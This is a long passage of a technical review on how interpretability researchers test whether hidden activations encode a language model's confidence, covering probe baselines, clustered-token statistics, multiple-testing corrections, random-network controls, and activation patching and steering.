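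In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4B model had an AUROC of 0.814, which fell to 0.729 after controls. It beat a classifier based on features of the text by 0.035, with a narrow interval. This is good evidence that the activations contain information those features lack, but the output probabilities might contain it too, which a text baseline does not test.

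Probes also have an advantage over raw top-1 probability because researchers train them on graded answers, and this advantage is unrelated to their use of activations. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes matched or beat the output-based measures before recalibration. After Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve to graded answers, the output-based measures generally had lower calibration error, though a linear probe still had the best Brier score by a small margin.

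Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, make this comparison for six models on three tasks. Their score measures how well a confidence estimate guides decisions to trust or reject answers, averaged over different costs of error. It is 1 for perfect decisions and 0.75 for a constant estimate when half the answers are right. The output confidence here is the product of the answer's token probabilities:

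| Task | Raw output confidence | Recalibrated output confidence | Middle-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Calling software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summarising papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Activations seem to outperform raw confidence on every task, but mostly through recalibration, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement on summaries. Activations add the most beyond recalibration on tool calls, where the gain is 0.09. The layers shown were the best at their depth, which may slightly inflate the gains from activations.

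The earlier *MICE for CATs* study found the same pattern in calibration. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smoothed calibration error was 0.312 for raw confidence, 0.027 after recalibration and 0.025 for a classifier that also used the intermediate layers. The intermediate layers helped more with deciding which tool calls to run, and the study reports significant gains over recalibrated confidence on that task.

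A stricter design takes the output baseline from the same position as the activations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) asks a model a yes/no question about a medical answer and compares a probe with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the same position. Any advantage of the probe must then come from its training or from information in the activations that those two probabilities omit. The study also uses mean token entropy and agreement among samples as baselines.

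A probe that beats top-1 probability statistically may still have little practical value. Carmichael counted the errors that a probe flagged and top-1 probability missed, defining an error as a token with above-median loss. When each method flagged 20% of tokens in GPT-2 Small, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have reached 13.0%. On three question-answering tasks, the figure was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine tests. Carmichael didn't calculate a random baseline for those tasks, so the preprint's claim that the probe catches one in eight confident errors may reflect little more than chance. On confident falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

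Question difficulty can make a probe look better than the output even against a fair baseline. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, another single-author preprint, studied a 2.6B model that runs its layers four times for each token. On GSM8K, a classifier using the length and token probabilities of the solution had an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.797. Kirin's audit undermines this result. The text given to the probe sometimes ended where the correct number first appeared, so where it ended depended on the answer key. Many solutions marked wrong had simply run out of tokens.

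On logic puzzles, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from solutions that hadn't stated an answer by that point. A probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On another 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as hidden states. Adding hidden states to that baseline gave an uncertain gain of about 0.05. Much of the probe's success could have come from recognising hard puzzles.

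Comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 84%, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty. But a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well, so much of the information was also in the text the probed model had already written.

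## Dependent tokens, many candidate units and untrained-network baselines

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent and that the researcher chose one hypothesis in advance. Studies of top-1 probability often violate both assumptions by taking hundreds of tokens from each document and searching thousands of units for the strongest correlation.

### Why tokens from one document count for less

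Tokens from the same legal contract share a topic and style, and clauses often repeat. If the contract is easy for a model to predict, the model's top-1 probability tends to be high throughout, and a neuron that responds to legal language tends to be active throughout. Another hundred tokens from the same contract therefore add little evidence about whether the neuron tracks confidence in general.

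Economists face the same problem with workers in one industry or pupils in one school, and they call such groups clusters. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for its size, known as the Moulton factor:

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1) · r₁ · r₂

Here m is the number of tokens per document, and r₁ is the correlation between the activations of two tokens from the same document. r₂ is the same correlation for the regression error, the part of confidence that the activation doesn't predict. The usual formula underestimates the variance of the estimated slope by this factor.

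With 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and both correlations at 0.2, the factor is 1 + 499 × 0.04 = 21. The 500,000 tokens are worth about 24,000 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 4.6 times the usual one. Longer documents hardly help, while more documents help a lot:

| Sample | Tokens | Variance factor | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 documents of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 21 | 24,000 |
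| 1,000 documents of 5,000 tokens | 5,000,000 | 201 | 25,000 |
| 5,000 documents of 100 tokens | 500,000 | 5 | 101,000 |

Even weak correlations matter in large clusters. Cameron and Miller recount Moulton's study of the earnings of 18,946 Americans, in which the errors of people from the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. The factor was 13.3 for a predictor that was the same for everyone in a state. Uneven cluster sizes increase the factor. If the 1,000 documents still average 500 tokens but their lengths have a standard deviation of 500, Cameron and Miller's adjustment raises the factor from 21 to 41.

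Two units measured on the same text can need very different corrections for dependence between tokens. A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) had 40 clusters of 10 observations and an error correlation of 0.771. The variance factor, by which the usual formula's variance must be multiplied, was 7.94 for a predictor that was constant within each cluster and 0.229 for one that varied only within clusters. A neuron that detects a document's topic resembles the first predictor, while one that detects word fragments is closer to the second. For the word-fragment neuron, the usual formula may overstate the uncertainty.

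Only r₂ matters for an average, such as a model's mean top-1 probability. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the effective sample size for n tasks with m runs each as nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.2, the 500,000 tokens have an effective sample size of only about 5,000. The same formula applies to studies that sample many answers to each question.

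The Moulton factor can also be close to 1 when clustering matters. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated 100,323 observations in 100 clusters, with both within-cluster correlations at about 0.001. The formula gives a factor of almost exactly 1, yet allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100. The slope was 1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so the estimate depended on the mix of clusters. A neuron whose activation rises with confidence in computer code and falls with it in prose would create the same problem.

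Abadie and colleagues argue that the smaller standard error was correct in their simulation because the sample included every cluster in the population. Interpretability researchers usually have only a thousand or so documents out of billions and want their conclusions to hold for the rest, so they need the larger standard error.

### Resampling documents and mixed models

The simplest remedy is to resample whole documents, which is called a cluster bootstrap:

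1. Draw 1,000 documents at random from the 1,000 in the sample, allowing repeats, and keep all the tokens of each.
2. Calculate the correlation between activation and confidence.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Resampling whole clusters works for Spearman's correlation and AUROC as well as for Pearson's correlation. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, prefer a different bootstrap for linear regressions but note that resampling whole clusters suits a wider range of models. It also takes little compute, since the activations don't change and the researcher runs the language model only once.

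They also describe a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time:

variance = ((G − 1)/G) · Σ (b₍g₎ − b)²

Here G is the number of clusters, b is the estimate from all clusters and b₍g₎ is the estimate without cluster g. If dropping any one of 1,000 documents shifts a slope by 0.0005, the standard error is about 0.016. The jackknife also shows whether one document, such as a long table of numbers, produces most of the result.

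Researchers have to decide what counts as a cluster. Passages from one article belong in the same cluster, and so do questions written from one template. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clusters that are too small generally lead to far too many false positives. Clusters that are too large reduce statistical power and can also produce some false positives, especially when there are few clusters. One cautious rule is to use whichever grouping gives the largest standard error.

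A study of twenty long books would have trouble however it grouped the tokens. Cameron and Miller say that "few" clusters can mean anything from under 20 to under 50, depending on the data, and that with few clusters the usual corrections give confidence intervals that are too narrow. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, concludes that no method is reliable in every case.

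Mixed models describe the dependence explicitly:

confidence = c + b · activation + u + e

The term u is a random shift shared by all the tokens in a document, and e is separate for each token. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of 2, then r₂ is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. When this statistical model is right, it gives valid intervals and a more precise slope than ordinary regression. Log-odds suit it better than raw probabilities.

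The shared shift assumes that a document affects all its tokens equally. MacKinnon and colleagues show that when it doesn't, some dependence between tokens remains, and that subtracting each document's average has the same limitation. The researcher can also let the slope b vary between documents, which covers the case of code and prose. Resampling documents doesn't require choosing which effects vary between documents, so it is a useful check on a mixed model.

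### Large samples and tiny correlations

With 500,000 independent tokens, any correlation above 1.96/√500,000 = 0.0028 is significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.003 would pass, although it explains only 0.0009% of the variance. Correcting for the dependence between tokens in the same document raises the cut-off to 0.013, which is still tiny.

With enough text, nearly every unit's correlation with top-1 probability would be statistically significant, because few are likely to be exactly zero. A more informative test is whether the whole confidence interval lies above the smallest correlation that would matter, such as 0.1.

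### Testing thousands of units

If none of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons had any relation to top-1 probability, about 1,840 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The strongest correlation would also look impressive in a small sample:

| Independent observations | Cut-off for one neuron at 5% | Typical best of 36,864 unrelated neurons | Bonferroni cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
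| 24,000 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 500,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0061 | 0.0068 |

The best of the unrelated neurons would score slightly lower if the neurons were correlated with one another, as real ones are.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here a neuron counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/36,864, or about 0.0000014. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, regardless of how the neurons depend on one another.

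This guarantee holds only if the p-values are correct. If a researcher treats 500,000 tokens from 1,000 documents as independent, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0068. But the true standard error is about 0.0065, so an unrelated neuron passes 29% of the time, and nearly 11,000 neurons would pass a test designed to pass none. The researcher therefore has to correct for dependence between tokens in the same document before correcting for the number of units.

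Researchers who are looking for candidates to study further can often accept a few false positives. They can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected units. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/N) · q

where k is the position in the list and q is the target rate. It selects that unit and all those before it. Here are five units with a q of 0.05:

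| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

An uncorrected test would select four of these units, and a Bonferroni correction would select only one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N extends the guarantee to any dependence, but for 36,864 neurons this sum is about 11, so the test loses much of its power.

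A permutation test can account for the dependence between units. The researcher cuts every document to the same length, randomly shuffles whole sequences of confidence values among the documents, and records the largest correlation of any unit with the shuffled values. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of this maximum over many shuffles. Moving whole sequences preserves the similarity between tokens in a document, which shuffling single tokens would destroy.

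### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different method to control the false discovery rate among sparse-autoencoder features. Training penalises both the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error and the total size of its feature activations, so it rebuilds each activation vector from only a few features.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the researcher generates it without using the target, so it has no information about the target beyond what the real features contain. A feature that matters should be more useful than its knockoff for predicting the target, while an irrelevant feature should be more useful only about half the time.

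Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with 4,096 texts from a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features at layer 3, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. A regression then predicted the label from these features and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Each feature's score was

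W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

Irrelevant features are equally likely to have positive and negative scores, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false positives among the strongly positive ones. The cut-off is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

With q at 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 features passed. This means at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

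Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the method can't establish the second. It tests whether a feature adds information to the other 511, so two features that both detect praise may each look unnecessary. Some features may also have real effects too weak to detect. Enkhbayar describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but the method relies on irrelevant features getting such scores by chance.

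The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being faithful copies. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a normal distribution, which poorly describes values that are often zero. Even with perfect knockoffs, a q of 0.1 limits the share of false selections only on average over many repetitions, so the paper is wrong to suggest reporting that "at most 10%" of these 129 are false. The experiment used one model, one layer and one random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data.

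A researcher could study confidence instead of sentiment by replacing the labels with the log-odds of the top token. The method assumes independent observations, so the safest sample would have one token from each document.

### Selecting and measuring on the same data

A correction for multiple testing helps to decide which units have a real correlation, but it doesn't make the size of that correlation trustworthy. The best known warning about this comes from brain imaging. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, collected 274 significant correlations between brain activity and personal traits from 55 articles. Many were above 0.8, which seemed too high because noisy measurements limit how strongly two variables can correlate:

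observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for brain scans. With those reliabilities, even a perfect correlation between the underlying quantities would be observed as only about 0.75 (they print 0.74).

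They asked the 55 teams behind the articles how they had done the calculations, and 53 replied. In 28 of the studies, the team had correlated the trait with activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, and then used the same data to report the correlation only for the voxels where it was high. High correlations come partly from real relations and partly from chance noise, so choosing the highest ones favors voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation.

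The typical search for a confidence neuron has the same flaw. Among 36,864 neurons unrelated to confidence, the highest correlation with confidence on 300 samples is near 0.25, and a scatter plot of those samples would show a convincing trend. On 300 new samples, the same neuron's correlation would usually be within 0.06 of zero.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the brain correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance cut-offs. With 300 samples, for example, a neuron needs a correlation of 0.27 to pass the Bonferroni test (see the table of cut-offs above). A neuron with a true correlation of 0.15 passes only about 1% of the time, and when it does, its measured correlation is almost double the true one. Stricter testing therefore reduces false positives but exaggerates the effects that survive. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s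 (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought Vul and colleagues had overstated their case and cast unfair suspicion on standard methods, partly because researchers in the field already knew they had to account for multiple tests.

The remedy is to choose units on one set of documents and measure them on another. The split has to be by document because neighbouring tokens share much of the same chance variation. The layer, probe settings and confidence measure also have to be chosen on the first set. If the researcher selects twenty neurons to test on the second set, the results need correcting for only twenty tests.

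Held-out data is much easier to get for language models than in brain imaging, because a researcher can run the model on more text. Measurement noise is also a smaller problem, since the same prompt gives practically the same activations and top-1 probability each time. Noise matters more when a study estimates confidence by sampling answers. If agreement among samples has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect internal measure could only reach a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with it.

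### Networks that have learned nothing

Held-out data cannot rule out a correlation that is real but unrelated to what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions.

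The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, using random weights. It averages the activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review is positive. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level. A probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

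A Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction should remove the correlations, since each is weak. The probe's success, however, isn't a statistical accident. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the average retains some information about them, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network represents sentiment.

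The proposed test compares the trained network with many randomised copies. The researcher applies the whole method to each copy and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100. The paper tries the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time:

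| Target and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of a named place, Pythia 160M | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | Last layers clearly better, by a small amount |

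For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and the trained layers added a little.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference. A Bonferroni correction over twelve layers also requires a p-value below 0.0042, which needs at least 239 random networks, and the test used only 100.

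Testing each neuron of GPT-2 Small in this way would take over 700,000 random networks. It would also make little sense, because neuron 2378 in a random network does not correspond to neuron 2378 in the trained one. A researcher can instead compare the trained and random networks on one result of the whole search, such as the held-out correlation of the best neuron.

For top-1 probability, the researcher also has to choose which model's confidence the random network's activations should predict. Predicting the trained model's top-1 probability tests how much of it depends on simple facts about the input, such as the current token. Much of it may, since almost any network can distinguish "Burkina" from "the". Predicting the random network's own top-1 probability tests how much of the correlation comes from the architecture, because a random network's final activations also determine its output.

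### Control tasks

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, keep the trained network but change what the probe predicts. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the scores on the real and random labels is called selectivity.

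For confidence, the researcher could assign each token a value drawn at random from the observed top-1 probabilities. Suppose a probe reaches a held-out correlation of 0.80 with the real top-1 probability and 0.70 with the random values. The probe can clearly memorise tokens, so much of the 0.80 could come from learning the average confidence after each token. A simpler probe that scored 0.75 and 0.20 would be better evidence that the activations encode confidence in an accessible form.

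A control task tests how flexible the probe is, and a random network tests how much training contributes. Shuffling the labels, as Carmichael did, tests neither, because shuffled labels have no link to the words, so even a probe that memorises tokens will fail on held-out text. A probe that fails on shuffled labels may therefore still have found only token identity in the real ones.

### Objections to random baselines

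A trained model that fails to beat a random network may still use the information being tested. For example, it may well use the identity of the current token to set its confidence, even though a random network encodes that token equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that, in its test for parts of speech, layers that fail may still contain the information.

Beating a random network is also a low standard, as the paper acknowledges. Better probe performance on the trained network shows that training changed what the probe can decode, but many different changes could produce that result. Random networks can differ from trained ones in the scale and spread of their activations, so a probe may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the information they hold.

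The choice of baseline can change the result. If the random versions of Pythia had used random embeddings too, their scores on place names would probably have been much lower, and the trained layers would have looked more impressive. The paper lists several alternatives, including resetting only some layers, using a partly trained version of the model, and rotating the activations at random. Rotation is a useful baseline for claims about individual neurons because it mixes their activations while keeping all the information. It doesn't work for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation by changing its weights.

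A more basic objection is that no baseline can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, a probe can predict confidence about equally well from either one, and both will beat a random network. The paper calls this underspecification and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. It exempts exploratory work from the random-network comparison, provided that the study presents the neurons it finds as candidates.

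## Testing by intervention whether an activation sets confidence

A correlation between an activation and top-1 probability, however well controlled, can't show that changing the activation would change the probability. To test this, researchers alter the activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The result depends on how they choose the activation, what they replace it with, and how they measure the output.

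### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation, the method used for the entropy-neuron results, replaces an activation with zero or its average. If ablating a neuron lowers the top-1 probability, the neuron was raising it on that input. But ablation also disrupts anything else the neuron does, so zeroing a neuron that matters for grammar may lower the top-1 probability only because it makes the model worse at English.

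Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes three runs:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which favours "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved value, and see whether the output moves towards "Paris".

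The two prompts share a language, a sentence structure and a question about location, so the patch tests only what differs between them. A study of confidence therefore needs pairs of prompts with the same most likely answer but different probabilities for it. Patching between prompts with different answers will mostly identify the components that determine the answer.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a model is confident only when two attention heads both recognise the subject. Restoring either head alone in the corrupted run does nothing,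 but corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the confidence. If either head is enough, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the confidence back, but corrupting one in the clean run does nothing. In both cases, one of the two experiments would miss both heads, so an unchanged output is not enough to conclude that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* draws that conclusion.

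Other components can also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of the ablated component's contribution to the logits, so the ablation changed the logits by only about 30% of that contribution.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream r:

new r = r + α · v

The researcher can vary the strength α and its sign to see whether the output responds in proportion.

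| Method | What it adds to a correlation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Whether the output depends on the component | General damage, backup components |
| Patching | Whether the component carries the difference between two inputs | Effects that need several components at once |
| Steering | Whether moving along a direction is enough to change the output | Pushes larger than any that occur naturally |

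### The same push from different starting points

Suppose an intervention adds 1 to the top token's logit and leaves every other logit alone. Its apparent size depends on the starting probability and on the scale:

| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.380 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 1 |
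| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 |

Adding 1 logit to the top token raises its probability about 37 times less from 0.99 than from 0.5. For very small increases in the logit, the change in probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that an increase of 2 logits can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

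Suppose two neurons each raise the top token's logit by one, but one is active on hard questions and the other on easy ones. An ablation study that averages changes in probability will rank the first far above the second. If most of a chat model's top-1 probabilities are near 1, this average mainly reflects the few positions where the model was unsure. The two neurons have equal effects on the log-odds, so reporting the change on both scales shows how much of the gap between them comes from the starting probability.

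### Choosing a patching metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of metric changes the findings. One of their tasks used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They measured the effect of each patch by the probability of "Mary", by the divergence of the whole output distribution from the clean one, and by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They put the logit difference on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

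patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

Earlier work had found two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they detected both heads with the logit difference and the divergence, but only one with probability. The correct name already has a low probability in a corrupted run, so a head that lowers its logit can reduce that probability only slightly. For example, if "Mary" starts at 0.01, lowering its logit by one reduces its probability by 0.006, while raising the logit by one increases it by 0.017. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

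Log-probability would also reveal a harmful head, since a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0037 is a loss of 0.99 nats. But when the probability is near 1, log-probability flattens out almost exactly as probability does, so it works better for corrupted runs than for confident ones.

Counting how many predictions flip is an even cruder measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on the same task. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. A patch that halved every difference would lower the average to about 1.75, and the corresponding ratio to about 6, without flipping any predictions. The paper argues for using the logit difference as the main measure instead of the share of flips.

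Later studies use different metrics. *A Implies B* (2024) uses a normalised logit difference, which it describes as often adopted, while *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) sums the probabilities of all the words that fit a figurative or a literal reading. Summing makes sense when several words express the same meaning, but the total still saturates near 1. Converting the total to log-odds would keep the grouping and remove the upper limit.

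How researchers corrupt the prompt can matter as much as the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names and subjects with adding random noise to the token embeddings. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the middle layers two to five times as high as the swaps did. On the name task, it made a normally helpful first-layer head appear harmful. They suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they received in training. This is a particular problem for research on confidence, because such inputs may change a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

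### What logit difference misses when the scale changes

An intervention can also change confidence by rescaling all the logits, as entropy neurons do. The logit difference responds to this, but it can't tell a change of scale from a change in the evidence for one answer:

| Logits | First minus second | First minus third | Top-1 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.867 |
| All shrunk by a fifth: 4, 2.4, 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.805 |
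| Second token favoured: 5, 3.4, 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.820 |

The logits of the top two tokens differ by 1.6 in both altered cases. The cases can be distinguished by comparing the logit gaps between several pairs of tokens, since rescaling shrinks every gap by the same factor, or by repeating the intervention with the final normalisation frozen.

Averaging logit differences across prompts can hide a change of scale. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 on half of the prompts and −4 on the other half. Shrinking every logit by a fifth changes these differences to 3.2 and −3.2, so the average is still zero. But if these are the only two candidates, the top-1 probability falls from 0.982 to 0.961 on every prompt. Averaging the absolute differences, or the log-odds of each prompt's top token, would show the fall.

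The logit difference also leaves out every token outside the pair. A patch that lowered the logits of "Mary" and "John" by four each would leave their difference unchanged, even if "the" became the most likely next word. The log-odds of the top token depend on the logits of all the alternatives, so they suit a study of top-1 probability better.

### Interventions behind a "do I know this?" probe

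In *SCIURus* (NAACL 2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues intervened on language models to test whether the components that produce a model's answer also produce its estimate of whether it knows the answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of mostly factual questions. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and trained a probe on the last layer's output at the final prompt token to predict the share that were correct. They changed parts of the model and recorded the effects on its answers and on the probe's output.

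In the patching test, they replaced the embeddings of the question's subject with zeros and restored the clean activations at one location at a time. If the same components serve both purposes, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both outcomes:

(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the correct first token and p is the probe's output. If a restoration raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, and its clean value is 0.8, m should also recover by half. In most cases this rule explained over 60% of the variance in m. It fit significantly better than a version with shuffled locations, at the 5% level, on 403 of the 414 questions tested across the eight models.

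One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View. Restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model has components that suppress copying from the question.

The ablation results agree less closely. They zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and predicted that the drop in accuracy would equal the change in the probe's output. This prediction did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. In six combinations R² was negative, so the prediction was less accurate than a constant. They also zeroed random sets of layers and used regression to estimate each layer's effect on accuracy and on the probe's output. The two effects were significantly related in 31 of 32 combinations,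 with R² between 0.06 and 0.53 and a median of 0.20.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the two functions largely share components. However, much of the overlap arises because the probe's input is the last layer's output, the same vector from which the model computes its first answer token. An ablation that damages this vector will disturb both the probe and the answer. A useful control would be a second probe on the same vector, trained to predict something unrelated to confidence, such as the question's topic. If the same ablations lowered its accuracy, the overlap would be weak evidence about uncertainty in particular. The probes were also weak on some datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.70 on school science questions, where 0.50 is chance.

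Saturation may also explain why their interventions usually affected the probe more than the model. If the log-odds fall by 1, a correct-token probability of 0.99 drops only to 0.97, while a probe output of 0.7 drops to 0.46. Comparing the changes in log-odds would show whether the interventions really affect the model less.

### A vector built from confidence will move confidence

To steer confidence, researchers usually collect inputs on which the model was sure and inputs on which it was unsure, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Adding the resulting vector tends to raise the top-1 probability, and simple algebra explains why. Suppose that the log-odds of the top token are roughly a linear function of the residual vector h at some layer, g · h + c. If μ(high) and μ(low) are the averages of the two groups, then adding α times their difference changes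 the log-odds by

α · g · (μ(high) − μ(low)) = α · (average log-odds of the high group − average log-odds of the low group)

The right-hand side is positive because the researcher chose the groups that way. If the questions the model was confident about happened to be on geography and the ones it was unsure about on sport, the vector would mostly encode the topic, but the formula would still predict a rise in confidence. Real networks aren't linear, so the rise isn't guaranteed, but observing it is only weak evidence of what the vector represents.

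A better test is whether the vector changes a separate behaviour that should depend on confidence, such as declining to answer. Kumaran and colleagues set out to test this.

### Four phases of answering and abstaining

They converted SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a four-option test, with wrong options written by a small Gemma model. They used 1,000 questions to fit each model's temperature and another 1,000 for the main experiments. The study had four phases:

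- In Phase 1 the model had to choose one of the four options. The rescaled probability of its choice served as its confidence. In a separate query, the model rated its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
- In Phase 2 the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
- In Phase 3 they steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the Phase 2 questions.
- In Phase 4 they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

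| Model | Phase 1 accuracy | Phase 2 abstention | Confidence at which it abstains half the time | Weight on confidence relative to the threshold, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 |

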